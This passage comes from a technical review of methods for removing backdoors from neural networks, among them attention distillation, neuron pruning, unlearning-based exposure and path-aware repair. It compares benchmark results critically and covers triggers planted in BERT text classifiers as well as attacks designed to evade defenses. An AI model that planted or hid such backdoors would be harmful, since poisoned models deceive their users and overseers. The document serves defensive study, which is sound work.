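NAD had the lowest average ASR by a wide margin, and it lost the least clean accuracy. Mode connectivity repair did better on BadNets and SIG, but by less than one percentage point, which probably means nothing.

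Li and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of attention map incidentally shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. One kind adds up the channels and the other averages them. They differ only by a constant factor, which normalization removes, so they should work equally well. Without squaring, though, the ASR after five epochs was 6.89% for the sum and 12.28% for the average. With squaring, it was 4.21% for the sum and 4.60% for the average. Chance can therefore produce a gap of about five points, which is much smaller than NAD's lead on Trojan or Blend.

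Fine-tuning worked better against some attacks than one might expect. Li and colleagues suspect that data augmentation helped, because randomly cropped images have black padding at the edges, which may resemble the BadNets trigger. The model would then train on images that have something like the trigger but are correctly labeled.

The amount of clean data matters a great deal. With 20% of the training set, both NAD and mode connectivity repair reduced the average ASR to almost zero, and fine-tuning was about ten points behind. With 1%, NAD left an average ASR of 35.93% and lost 4.69 points of clean accuracy. NAD did no better here than against ten triggers with a shared target class, where the defender also had 1%, so the shortage of clean data alone could explain the ten-trigger result. In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) later proposed a distillation method that needs no clean data.

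Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They reasoned that NAD works by moving the model's response away from the trigger, so an attacker might hide the trigger where the model responds strongly anyway. They put a black-and-white square in the center of the picture, where most CIFAR-10 objects are, and varied its brightness. NAD reduced the ASR to between 3.98% and 5.83%. Fine-tuning did almost as well on the three fainter squares but left an ASR of 90.77% on the brightest.

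This adaptive attack is mild because it only moves an existing trigger. A more determined attacker could optimize the trigger, or train the model so that its attention maps look normal. Li and colleagues leave such stronger attacks to future work. They also adjusted the defense to the attack, with a $\beta$ of apparently 20,000 for the brightest square and 10,000 for the others. They measured the ASR directly after the repair, so these tests don't show whether further training would bring a backdoor back.

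### Choosing β without knowing the attack

The main results also depend on tuning $\beta$, which Li and colleagues did separately for each of the six attacks. A real defender could not do this, because they don't know which attack they face, or whether there is one, and can't measure the ASR without the trigger. The backdoor survives if $\beta$ is too low, but raising it too far reduces clean accuracy, and at 50,000 the model lost more than half of it. NAD's average ASR of 7.22% therefore depends on the defender already having a good value.

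Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which a defender can do using only clean images. The rule assumes that a larger $\beta$ always removes more of the backdoor, so the best choice is the largest $\beta$ that keeps clean accuracy acceptable.

The results in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* can be used to check this rule. The paper uses NAD as a baseline for a different defense, describes it as sensitive to its settings, and reports results for a range of $\beta$ values. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 27.74% at a $\beta$ of 500 and 1.20% at 1,500. At 5,000, clean accuracy fell to 19.91%.

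A defender willing to lose up to five points of clean accuracy could pick the largest tested $\beta$ that stays within that limit. The table compares the outcome with that of the paper's own choice, which was based on both clean accuracy and the ASR. The WaNet attack warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern.

| Dataset | Attack | β under the five-point rule | ASR under the rule | ASR with the paper's choice of β |
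| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1,500 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 1,000 | 1.51% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 1,000 | 9.49% | 9.49% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | BadNets | 7,000 | 16.99% | 5.81% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | Blend | 6,000 | 75.79% | 8.15% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | WaNet | 8,000 | 45.97% | 31.43% |

The rule works well on CIFAR-10, so the objection about $\beta$ matters less there than it first seems to. On ImageNet, a defender following the rule would be left with a Blend backdoor that still works three times out of four. Raising the limit on accuracy loss from five points to ten would reduce the ASR for the three ImageNet attacks to 5.81%, 15.12% and 28.58%, but that is a lot of accuracy to risk when the model may not have a backdoor.

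The assumption behind the rule doesn't always hold either. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 1.20% to 5.81% as $\beta$ went from 1,500 to 2,500. On a face dataset with a different network, useful values of $\beta$ were between 10 and 70, not in the thousands, and clean accuracy didn't fall steadily as $\beta$ increased. Against WaNet, clean accuracy was 84.27% at $\beta = 40$, 26.87% at 50 and 75.10% at 70.

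Some of this may be due to the implementation, because these tests compared attention maps at only one place in the network, whereas the original method used three. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack and defense code, has a separate $\beta$ for each of three layers, so a defender has even more values to choose. All this is hard to reconcile with the original paper's conclusion that NAD can work without "exhaustive hyperparameter tuning".

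### Attacks outside the original six

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues tested NAD as a baseline against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate after NAD was 20.40%, nearly three times the figure originally reported.

The increase comes almost entirely from the added attacks. Both papers ran BadNets, Trojan, Blend, SIG and Turner's clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. NAD averaged 8.03% over those five in the first paper and 8.86% in the second. It averaged 31.93% over the five attacks added in the second paper.

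| Added attack | ASR before NAD | ASR after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 88.52% | 58.68% |
| Deep Feature Space Trojan | 99.76% | 35.21% |
| Composite | about 91% | 33.11% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 22.50% |
| Latent backdoor | 99.13% | 10.16% |

The ten-attack average before any defense was 97.73%, which puts the starting ASR of the Composite attack at about 91%.

Most of these attacks manipulate the model's internal features rather than rely on a fixed pixel pattern. An attention map shows where a layer responds but not which channels respond, so it may miss a trigger that changes the features but not where the layer responds. NAD did well against Blend and SIG, though, whose triggers cover the whole image, so covering the image isn't enough by itself to defeat it. Feature collision dates from 2018, before NAD, so it wasn't designed to defeat NAD.

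NAD did worst against the Dynamic attack, which gives each picture its own trigger. On GTSRB, it left an ASR of 68.71% and reduced clean accuracy from 97.27% to 76.93%. Li and colleagues had chosen $\beta$ on this dataset for the best trade-off between the two, so a bad choice of $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the result. The other removal methods also failed. Mode connectivity repair left an ASR of 64.82%, and fine-pruning left 99.84%. The paper's new method, which trains a model from scratch on the poisoned data, had an ASR of 6.24%.

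### Attention Relation Graph Distillation

NAD compares the teacher and student one layer at a time. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that this ignores how the attention maps of different layers relate to each other. Their method, ARGD, treats the maps as the nodes of a graph and uses the distances between them as its edges. The student's loss then has three parts in addition to the classification loss:

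- a node loss, which compares the maps layer by layer as NAD does;
- an edge loss, which compares the distances between layers in the student with those in the teacher;
- an embedding loss, which compares each student map with the teacher's maps from all layers and gives more weight to the pairs that are most closely related.

Xia and colleagues, at East China Normal University, tested ARGD on the same six attacks with the same type of network and 5% of clean data. The average ASR was 2.41% and clean accuracy was 80.38%, compared with 5.70% and 79.04% for NAD. Most of the reduction in ASR came from the edge loss, which lowered it from 5.70% to 3.03% when added to the node loss.

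The claim in the abstract of a reduction in ASR of "up to 94.85%" relative to NAD is based on the result for Blend, where the ASR was 2.33% with NAD and 0.12% with the paper's method, a difference of about two percentage points. The largest difference in points was for SIG, where the ASR was 11.78% with NAD and 1.83% with the paper's method.

These results are hard to interpret because plain fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor behavior, which left little room to show that one distillation method is better than another. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 6.29%, and NAD improved on that by 0.59 points, compared with 30 points in the original paper. Against Trojan, fine-tuning left an ASR of 3.57%, whereas it left 71.76% in the original paper. Some of the backdoors were also weaker to begin with. Turner's clean-label attack, for example, had an ASR of 45.94% before any defense.

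ARGD's advantage is more convincing when clean data are scarce. With 1% of the training set, ARGD had an ASR of 3.58% and a clean accuracy of 76.57%, compared with 6.38% and 64.06% for NAD. But fine-tuning still reached 7.78% and 76.04%. Xia and colleagues didn't test the Dynamic or feature collision attacks, where NAD had the most room for improvement.

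## Removing a backdoor by finding and pruning its neurons

Attention distillation retrains the whole model, while pruning switches off individual neurons and can leave the rest unchanged. The defender therefore has to work out which neurons carry the backdoor. In an image network, a "neuron" usually means a whole channel. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, few enough to judge with little clean data.

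Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images. This test is crude because those neurons may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Two later methods find the backdoor neurons by deliberately damaging the model and observing how it fails.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb the neurons directly. They multiply each neuron's weights by a factor $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and choose the factors that most increase the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean pictures:

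$$\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the model's weights and biases, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor.

With the same $\epsilon$, two backdoored models made more errors than a clean one. Most of their errors misclassified pictures as the target class, although none of the pictures had the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean pictures, but a suitable change to its weights and bias can activate it without the trigger.

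Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to choose which neurons to remove. Each neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged), and the defender solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second favors masks that make the model hard to disturb. The defender then removes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and does no further training.

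Wu and Wang tested ANP on six backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, using 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.59% to 1.15%, and clean accuracy from 93.99% to 92.52%. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate lowered ASR almost as much, to 3.04%, but reduced clean accuracy to 86.95%.

ANP is also easier to tune than attention distillation. Any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 worked against BadNets, and Wu and Wang suggest that a defender can choose $\alpha$ on a known attack and reuse it against an unknown one. But a longer search for disturbances can weaken the defense. With $\epsilon=0.4$, pruning left the Blend attack with an ASR of 0.46% after a one-step search and 31.34% after a ten-step search. Wu and Wang think the longer search makes too many neurons look suspicious, which hides the ones that matter.

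### Unlearning, recovering and pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), whose authors include Ma and Jiang, proposes to make the model forget its normal task. The method, RNP, has three steps:

1. *Unlearn.* Train the model to be wrong on a small set of clean pictures $\mathcal{D}_d$, changing all its parameters $\theta$:
$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$
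2. *Recover.* Freeze the resulting parameters $\hat\theta$ and learn a mask over the neurons that makes the model right again on the same pictures:
$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\ell(f_{m\odot\hat\theta}(x),y)\big].$$
3. *Prune.* Remove the neurons with low mask values from the original model.

*Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a longer follow-up, explains why unlearning on clean pictures should expose the backdoor. An attacker wants the backdoor not to affect normal predictions, because a drop in clean accuracy would reveal it. Unlearning on clean pictures therefore mostly damages the normal function and leaves the backdoor working. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 500 pictures were enough, and the researchers stopped when clean accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

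The unlearned model then tends to predict the target class whatever the picture shows. Suppose it gives a clean picture of a dog a score of 2 for "dog" and 3 for the target class, "airplane", and one backdoor neuron supplies 2 of those 3 points. Setting that neuron's mask to 0 leaves "airplane" with 1 point, so the model labels the picture "dog" again. The simpler explanation of recovery is that it turns off the neurons that cause the wrong answers, since the mask starts at 1 and can only go down. Li and colleagues instead describe the backdoor neurons as being "repurposed".

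The follow-up tested this three-step procedure against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. All ten attacks changed the labels and poisoned 8% to 10% of the training data. The table gives the ASR remaining after each method. I-BAU is a removal method based on adversarial training.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | I-BAU | ANP | Unlearn, recover, prune |
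| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OnePixel | 16.11% | 3.21% | 12.12% | 0.33% | 1.10% |
| BadNets | 8.12% | 1.12% | 6.78% | 1.12% | 0.68% |
| Trojan | 57.12% | 6.56% | 15.78% | 2.20% | 1.93% |
| Blend | 62.12% | 15.44% | 13.41% | 0.53% | 0.03% |
| SIG | 17.71% | 23.35% | 31.44% | 2.91% | 0.09% |
| Adv (Turner's attack) | 24.32% | 15.71% | 24.23% | 53.32% | 0.38% |
| Smooth | 58.12% | 19.51% | 19.78% | 2.78% | 3.51% |
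| Nash | 87.69% | 35.43% | 37.98% | 48.23% | 2.31% |
| Dynamic | 52.79% | 21.12% | 18.91% | 9.80% | 4.00% |
| WaNet | 72.13% | 26.32% | 31.12% | 15.11% | 2.47% |
| Average ASR | 45.62% | 16.78% | 21.16% | 13.63% | 1.65% |
| Average clean accuracy | 87.11% | 89.48% | 88.95% | 90.48% | 91.36% |

Before any defense, the average ASR was 98.94% and clean accuracy was 91.87%. The three-step procedure had the lowest average ASR and lost the least accuracy. Most of its lead over ANP comes from Adv and Nash, and those two results are doubtful. In another of the paper's tables, also for CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, ANP left an ASR of 6.56% for Adv, 13.28% for Nash and 9.61% on average. The three-step procedure still did better, but the paper doesn't explain why ANP's result for a single attack differs by 47 points between the two tables.

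On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and five attacks, RNP reduced the average ASR from 91.89% to 10.08% and clean accuracy from 78.98% to 75.09%. ANP reduced ASR to 24.63% and clean accuracy to 65.89%. These figures come from the paper that introduced RNP, and all the attacks are older than RNP, so none was designed to evade it.

### Exposing the backdoor before using another defense

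The follow-up's main proposal is to use the unlearned model as the starting point for other defenses. Li and colleagues call it an *exposed model*, because the backdoor now dominates its behavior. They also tried three other ways of producing one:

- fine-tuning the model on clean pictures with random labels;
- pruning the neurons that clean pictures use;
- disturbing the weights to increase the loss, much as ANP does.

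They score each method by how much of the backdoor survives compared with the normal function. If ASR and CA are the exposed model's average attack success rate and clean accuracy over the first few epochs of exposure, the score is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{CA}}{\text{ASR}}.$$

Unlearning had the highest average score, 0.92, followed by disturbing the weights (0.88), random labels (0.76) and pruning (0.64). But a high score doesn't prove that the method has isolated a backdoor. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "airplane" has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, which gives a score of 0.90 even if it has no backdoor.

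The choice of class is better evidence, since the exposed models favored the attacker's target. But the target was "airplane" in every attack, so these results alone can't rule out that damaged models favor that class for some other reason. Wu and Wang's clean model provides a partial check. When they disturbed its neurons, its errors favored a different class, and the preference was weaker than the backdoored models' preference for the target. A defender who treats a favored class as a sign of a backdoor would still need a threshold that clean models don't cross.

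The next table compares six defenses on the original backdoored models and on models exposed by unlearning. The figures are averages over the ten attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets where it applies.

| Defense | Measure | Original model | Exposed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Detection rate | 52% | 100% |
| STRIP | AUROC | 53.91% | 90.94% |
| Fine-tuning | ASR left | 38.29% (92.20%) | 6.88% (89.69%) |
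| ANP | ASR left | 9.61% (91.92%) | 2.73% (90.91%) |
| Anti-backdoor learning | ASR left | 37.57% (86.04%) | 10.68% (90.81%) |
| Recover and prune | ASR left | 7.53% (91.04%) | 1.37% (91.40%) |

With an exposed model, Neural Cleanse only has to search for a trigger in the class the model predicts most often, not in every class. The paper gives Neural Cleanse's original average as 68%, but the ten individual values average 52%, so the gain is larger than reported.

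STRIP checks individual inputs by overlaying other images on them. If the prediction hardly changes, the input probably contains a trigger. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so STRIP's original 53.91% is little better than guessing. Exposure helped against nine of the ten attacks, but against Adv the AUROC fell from 97.82% to 92.93%. The paper describes low entropy (a confident prediction) as the sign of a trigger in one place and high entropy in another, so anyone reusing the method would need to check which predictions to flag.

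Perhaps the most interesting result is that unlearning followed by ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors without any pruning. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning works better when it disrupts the model more, and here the disruption lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points. Li and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Exposure can also fail badly for some combinations of attack and defense. Anti-backdoor learning, which normally works during training, left an ASR of 94.57% against the Adv attack after exposure by unlearning, but only 0.88% after exposure by disturbing the weights. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose between these exposure methods.

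Li and colleagues also applied the full procedure to BERT, a language model, with six attacks on each of four text datasets. Some triggers were rare words such as "cf", and others were whole sentences or sentence structures. The average ASR left on each dataset was between 16.98% and 24.09%, compared with 22.94% to 43.12% for fine-tuning. These rates are higher than the image results, but they include some ordinary mistakes. Two of the datasets have only two classes, positive and negative reviews, so misreading a review can count towards the ASR even if the trigger has no effect. On one of these datasets, the repaired models misclassified about 11% of ordinary text. An attack that plants the trigger across several layers of the network still had an ASR of around 40% on three of the four datasets.

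### When clean and backdoor behavior share neurons

Pruning works best if the backdoor has its own neurons. Li and colleagues' notation allows the clean and backdoor parameters to overlap, and removing a shared neuron damages both functions. When Wu and Wang learned a mask without perturbing the neurons, pruning more than 5% of them removed the backdoor but sharply reduced clean accuracy, because the mask hadn't separated the backdoor neurons from useful ones.

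How well fine-pruning works probably depends on the size of the network. It barely weakened BadNets on the small network in the attention distillation paper. On the larger ResNet-18, it left BadNets with an ASR of 5.34% in Wu and Wang's test and 8.12% in Li and colleagues', although both tests used less clean data.

Sharing may also depend on what the backdoor does. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studies backdoors with several target classes, where the attacker's chosen output depends on the picture's original class. The model must recognize that class before it can give the attacker's answer, so it uses much the same process as for clean pictures. That could explain why ANP did much worse in the ten-trigger test when the target was the next class in the list than when all the triggers shared one target. But having several targets doesn't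 by itself defeat pruning. In Wu and Wang's experiments, ANP reduced the ASR of a version of the Dynamic attack with a target for every class from 92.88% to 0.86%.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about clean-label attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The test removed the neurons that fired least on clean data until clean accuracy fell by four points. The ASR did not change in three of the settings. The largest drops in the others were 25 and 28 points, but these were too uncertain to count as a consistent effect. The test omitted the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning in fine-pruning.

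The paper's explanation for the failure is that a clean-label attacker doesn't directly change the weights, so the model has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses. But an attacker who changes labels doesn't directly change the weights either. Clean-label triggers also aren't always hard to prune. In Wu and Wang's tests, ANP reduced the ASR to 3.98% for Turner's attack and 0.28% for SIG. The failure may have more to do with spiking networks, or with choosing neurons by how often they fire.

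Fine-pruning also did poorly in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), which studies a clean-label backdoor that stays inactive until someone makes the model unlearn certain training examples. Once the backdoor was active, its ASR stayed high until the defender pruned many neurons, and by then clean accuracy had fallen substantially.

An attacker can also design a backdoor so that it doesn't stand out in the model's parameters. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) finds that many older attacks, including ones with well-hidden triggers, leave conspicuous backdoor neurons. It introduces Grond, an attack that limits how much the backdoor changes the parameters. The paper reports that Grond survives 17 defenses, including ANP and RNP, better overall than earlier attacks do. Grond requires control over training, so an attacker who can only poison a dataset can't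 use it.

Newer defenses try to find the backdoor neurons more reliably. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* argues that existing methods often misidentify these neurons and usually need labeled clean data, as ANP and RNP do. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) first selects the parts of the network that matter to both the clean and backdoor tasks, then learns a mask that should remove the backdoor when applied normally and the clean function when inverted. The paper reports much better results than earlier pruning methods, but its stated aim is only to narrow the gap between pruning and fine-tuning.

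## Whether removed backdoors come back

Most of the removal results so far rest on one measurement, the attack success rate (ASR) for the attacker's original trigger. A low ASR means that this trigger no longer works. But someone who says that a backdoor is "gone" could mean any of three things:

- **Original trigger:** the trigger planted in training no longer works.
- **Related triggers:** slightly altered versions of it don't work either.
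- **Later training:** further training on data that includes a few poisoned examples doesn't quickly restore the backdoor.

The claims about related triggers and later training only make sense if the repaired model is compared with one that never had a backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool clean models too, and training a clean model on enough poisoned pictures will give it a backdoor. A repaired model should therefore be no easier to attack than a clean one.

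### The original trigger on independent benchmarks

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets and four network architectures, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report 11,492 attack-defense pairings. They are independent of Ma and Jiang's group, although some of them developed FT-SAM, another defense discussed below.

To combine ASR and clean accuracy in one number, they use a *defense effectiveness rate*:

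$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy after the defense, as fractions. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a model to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy, would score about 0.95 based on the averages in its original paper.

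Most defenses did well against BadNets, while Blend, another early attack, remained difficult on all four datasets. Scores fell considerably on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Repaired models that stopped predicting the attacker's label also didn't always predict the correct one. For example, the prediction for a picture of a dog with the trigger might change from "airplane" to "cat", which lowers the ASR but is still wrong. This problem was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet.

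As the poisoning rate increased, the ASR remaining after NAD, fine-pruning or plain fine-tuning first rose and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this for fine-tuning against Turner's clean-label attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. With 10% poisoned, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the model more.

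This makes some earlier results look less general. The tests of NAD against six attacks and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) against ten both used poisoning rates of at least 5%. Backdoors planted with fewer poisoned pictures may be harder to remove by fine-tuning.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, apart from a few attacks. CLP, which prunes neurons without using any data, usually left a higher attack success rate as the poisoning rate rose. Two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, had results that varied widely across attacks. ANP, CLP and EP were highly sensitive to their pruning settings. ANP, EP and BNP also rely on batch normalization layers, which vision transformers normally lack. The benchmark's code includes RNP, but the analysis by poisoning rate doesn't cover it.

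*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and tested 16 defenses, including NAD but not ANP or RNP. NAD was among the best on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-100, where it left an average ASR of about 25% on convolutional networks. It reduced the ASR to 1% or less for simple added triggers, but Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack, was much harder to remove. On the full ImageNet dataset, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy regardless of architecture.

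Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the surveyed defenses had been tested against an adaptive attacker. Over 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for evaluation, so there is much less published evidence on large datasets.

### Slightly altered triggers

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) asked whether a backdoor survives in a repaired model that no longer responds to its trigger. They tested six defenses against seven attacks.

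To look inside the models, they picked out the neurons that the trigger affected most in the backdoored model. They then compared how those neurons responded to poisoned pictures in the backdoored, repaired and clean models. If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models at layer $l$, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored models, their *backdoor existence coefficient* is

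$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,A}^{(l)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. It stayed high for many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. This shows that the neurons still respond to the trigger much as before, but not that their response can still change the prediction. A defender can't calculate the coefficient in practice, because it requires the trigger and a clean version of the model.

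The more direct test was to alter the trigger slightly and see whether it worked again. The table gives average results for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18 network. "Full access" means the attacker can see the repaired model's parameters, and "queries only" means they can see only its outputs.

| Model | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger, full access | ASR, altered trigger, queries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
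| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Average of the six | 16.98% | 93.92% | 59.93% |
| Clean model | not given | 85.00% | 56.98% |

Neural Cleanse serves here as a removal method. It reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. SAU, like I-BAU, uses adversarial training, while FT-SAM and FST are modified forms of fine-tuning.

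The same kind of alteration that raised the success rate from 16.98% to 93.92% also succeeded 85% of the time on a clean model, which had no backdoor. When the attack used only queries, the clean model was more vulnerable than the models repaired by NAD, SAU or FST. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from image classifiers' general weakness to small, deliberate changes.

The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger in other experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, when the attacker had full access, altered triggers succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 85.15% and 68.80%.

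One set of results may also contain a copying error, because the seven full-access figures for I-BAU are identical to seven that Zhu, Liang and Wu give for FT-SAM in a different experiment. In that experiment, they prepared the altered triggers on other repaired models, and the ASR for NAD was 99.51%.

NAD's average ASR for the original trigger combines very different results across attacks. NAD reduced the ASR to under 6% for four attacks but left it at 47.64% for Blend, 70.77% for SSBA and 75.47% for LF, so it had not removed those three backdoors in the first place.

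Zhu, Liang and Wu tried adding random noise to every input, but this weakened the attack only when it also made the model much less accurate. With the strongest noise, the model repaired by FT-SAM was 70.12% accurate on clean pictures, and the altered trigger still worked 74.57% of the time. They don't propose a new removal method, but they suggest that future defenses should reduce the existence coefficient as well as the ASR. A defender can't optimize the coefficient directly, though.

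### Training a repaired model again

A company that repairs a backdoored model may later train it on new data for another task. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested the effect of including a very small number of pictures with the old trigger in that data. They used five defenses, three datasets and several networks. The table gives averages over four attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and uses it to repair the model, and PAM is their own method.

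| Model | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after later training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Repair using the real trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Clean model | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

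This is much more convincing than the altered-trigger results on CIFAR-10, because the same training barely affected the clean model. But the comparison depends on using very few poisoned pictures. Min and colleagues note that a few more would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR for BadNets. The test therefore measures how much faster a repaired model learns the backdoor than a clean model. It doesn't show that ordinary training on clean data would bring the backdoor back.

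Backdoors also came back less consistently on other networks. On a ResNet-50 treated with I-BAU, later training raised the attack success rate for BadNets to only 17.94%, compared with 100% on the ResNet-18.

Min and colleagues also altered individual pictures that already carried the trigger, without changing the repaired model. This raised the ASR by 66.13 points on average but had little effect on clean models. The contrast is partly by design, because an earlier version also fooled clean models and they added a penalty for fooling a model repaired with the real trigger. They describe the attack as requiring only queries, but to prepare it they also used the outputs of a retrained copy of the model, which an outsider might not be able to produce.

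### A repair that moves further from the backdoor

To explain why most repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

The mixture is the repaired model at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. For the five defenses, the attack success rate rose above 20% when the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the model repaired with the real trigger, it stayed low until that share passed 80%. The five defenses had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, leaving the model close to its backdoored state.

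Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to move the model further away. At each step, the defender temporarily shifts the current parameters $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}.$$

They calculate the training gradient at $\tilde W$, using clean pictures and correctly labeled pictures with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF. They then apply the update to $W$. The aim is for the final model to work even when its weights are moved part of the way back towards those of the backdoored model.

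PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet. After further training, the attack success rate averaged under 1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

Choosing $\rho$ raises the same difficulty as choosing NAD's $\beta$, since Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level. They also report that values above 0.3 gave broadly similar results.

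### Retests in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues, a team from Shenzhen, tested several of these methods for all three kinds of removal. They used ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and gave each defender clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set. BI-BAU is their own method.

| Repair method | Clean accuracy | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered inputs | ASR after later training |
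| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | not given | not given |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 56.19% | 68.33% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 44.99% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 44.84% | 52.98% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 45.74% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 30.72% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 12.48% |
| Real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 1.47% | 10.04% |

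RNP prunes the neurons that unlearning exposes. Its average ASR of 27.22% comes mostly from SIG, Narcissus and Adap-Patch, three attacks that it failed to remove in the first place. For the other seven, the ASR averaged 3.9% after the repair and 37.7% after later training. Results varied widely among these attacks. The ASR for BadNets stayed at 1.66%, while the ASR for ISSBA, whose trigger differs from picture to picture, rose from 0.40% to 92.50%.

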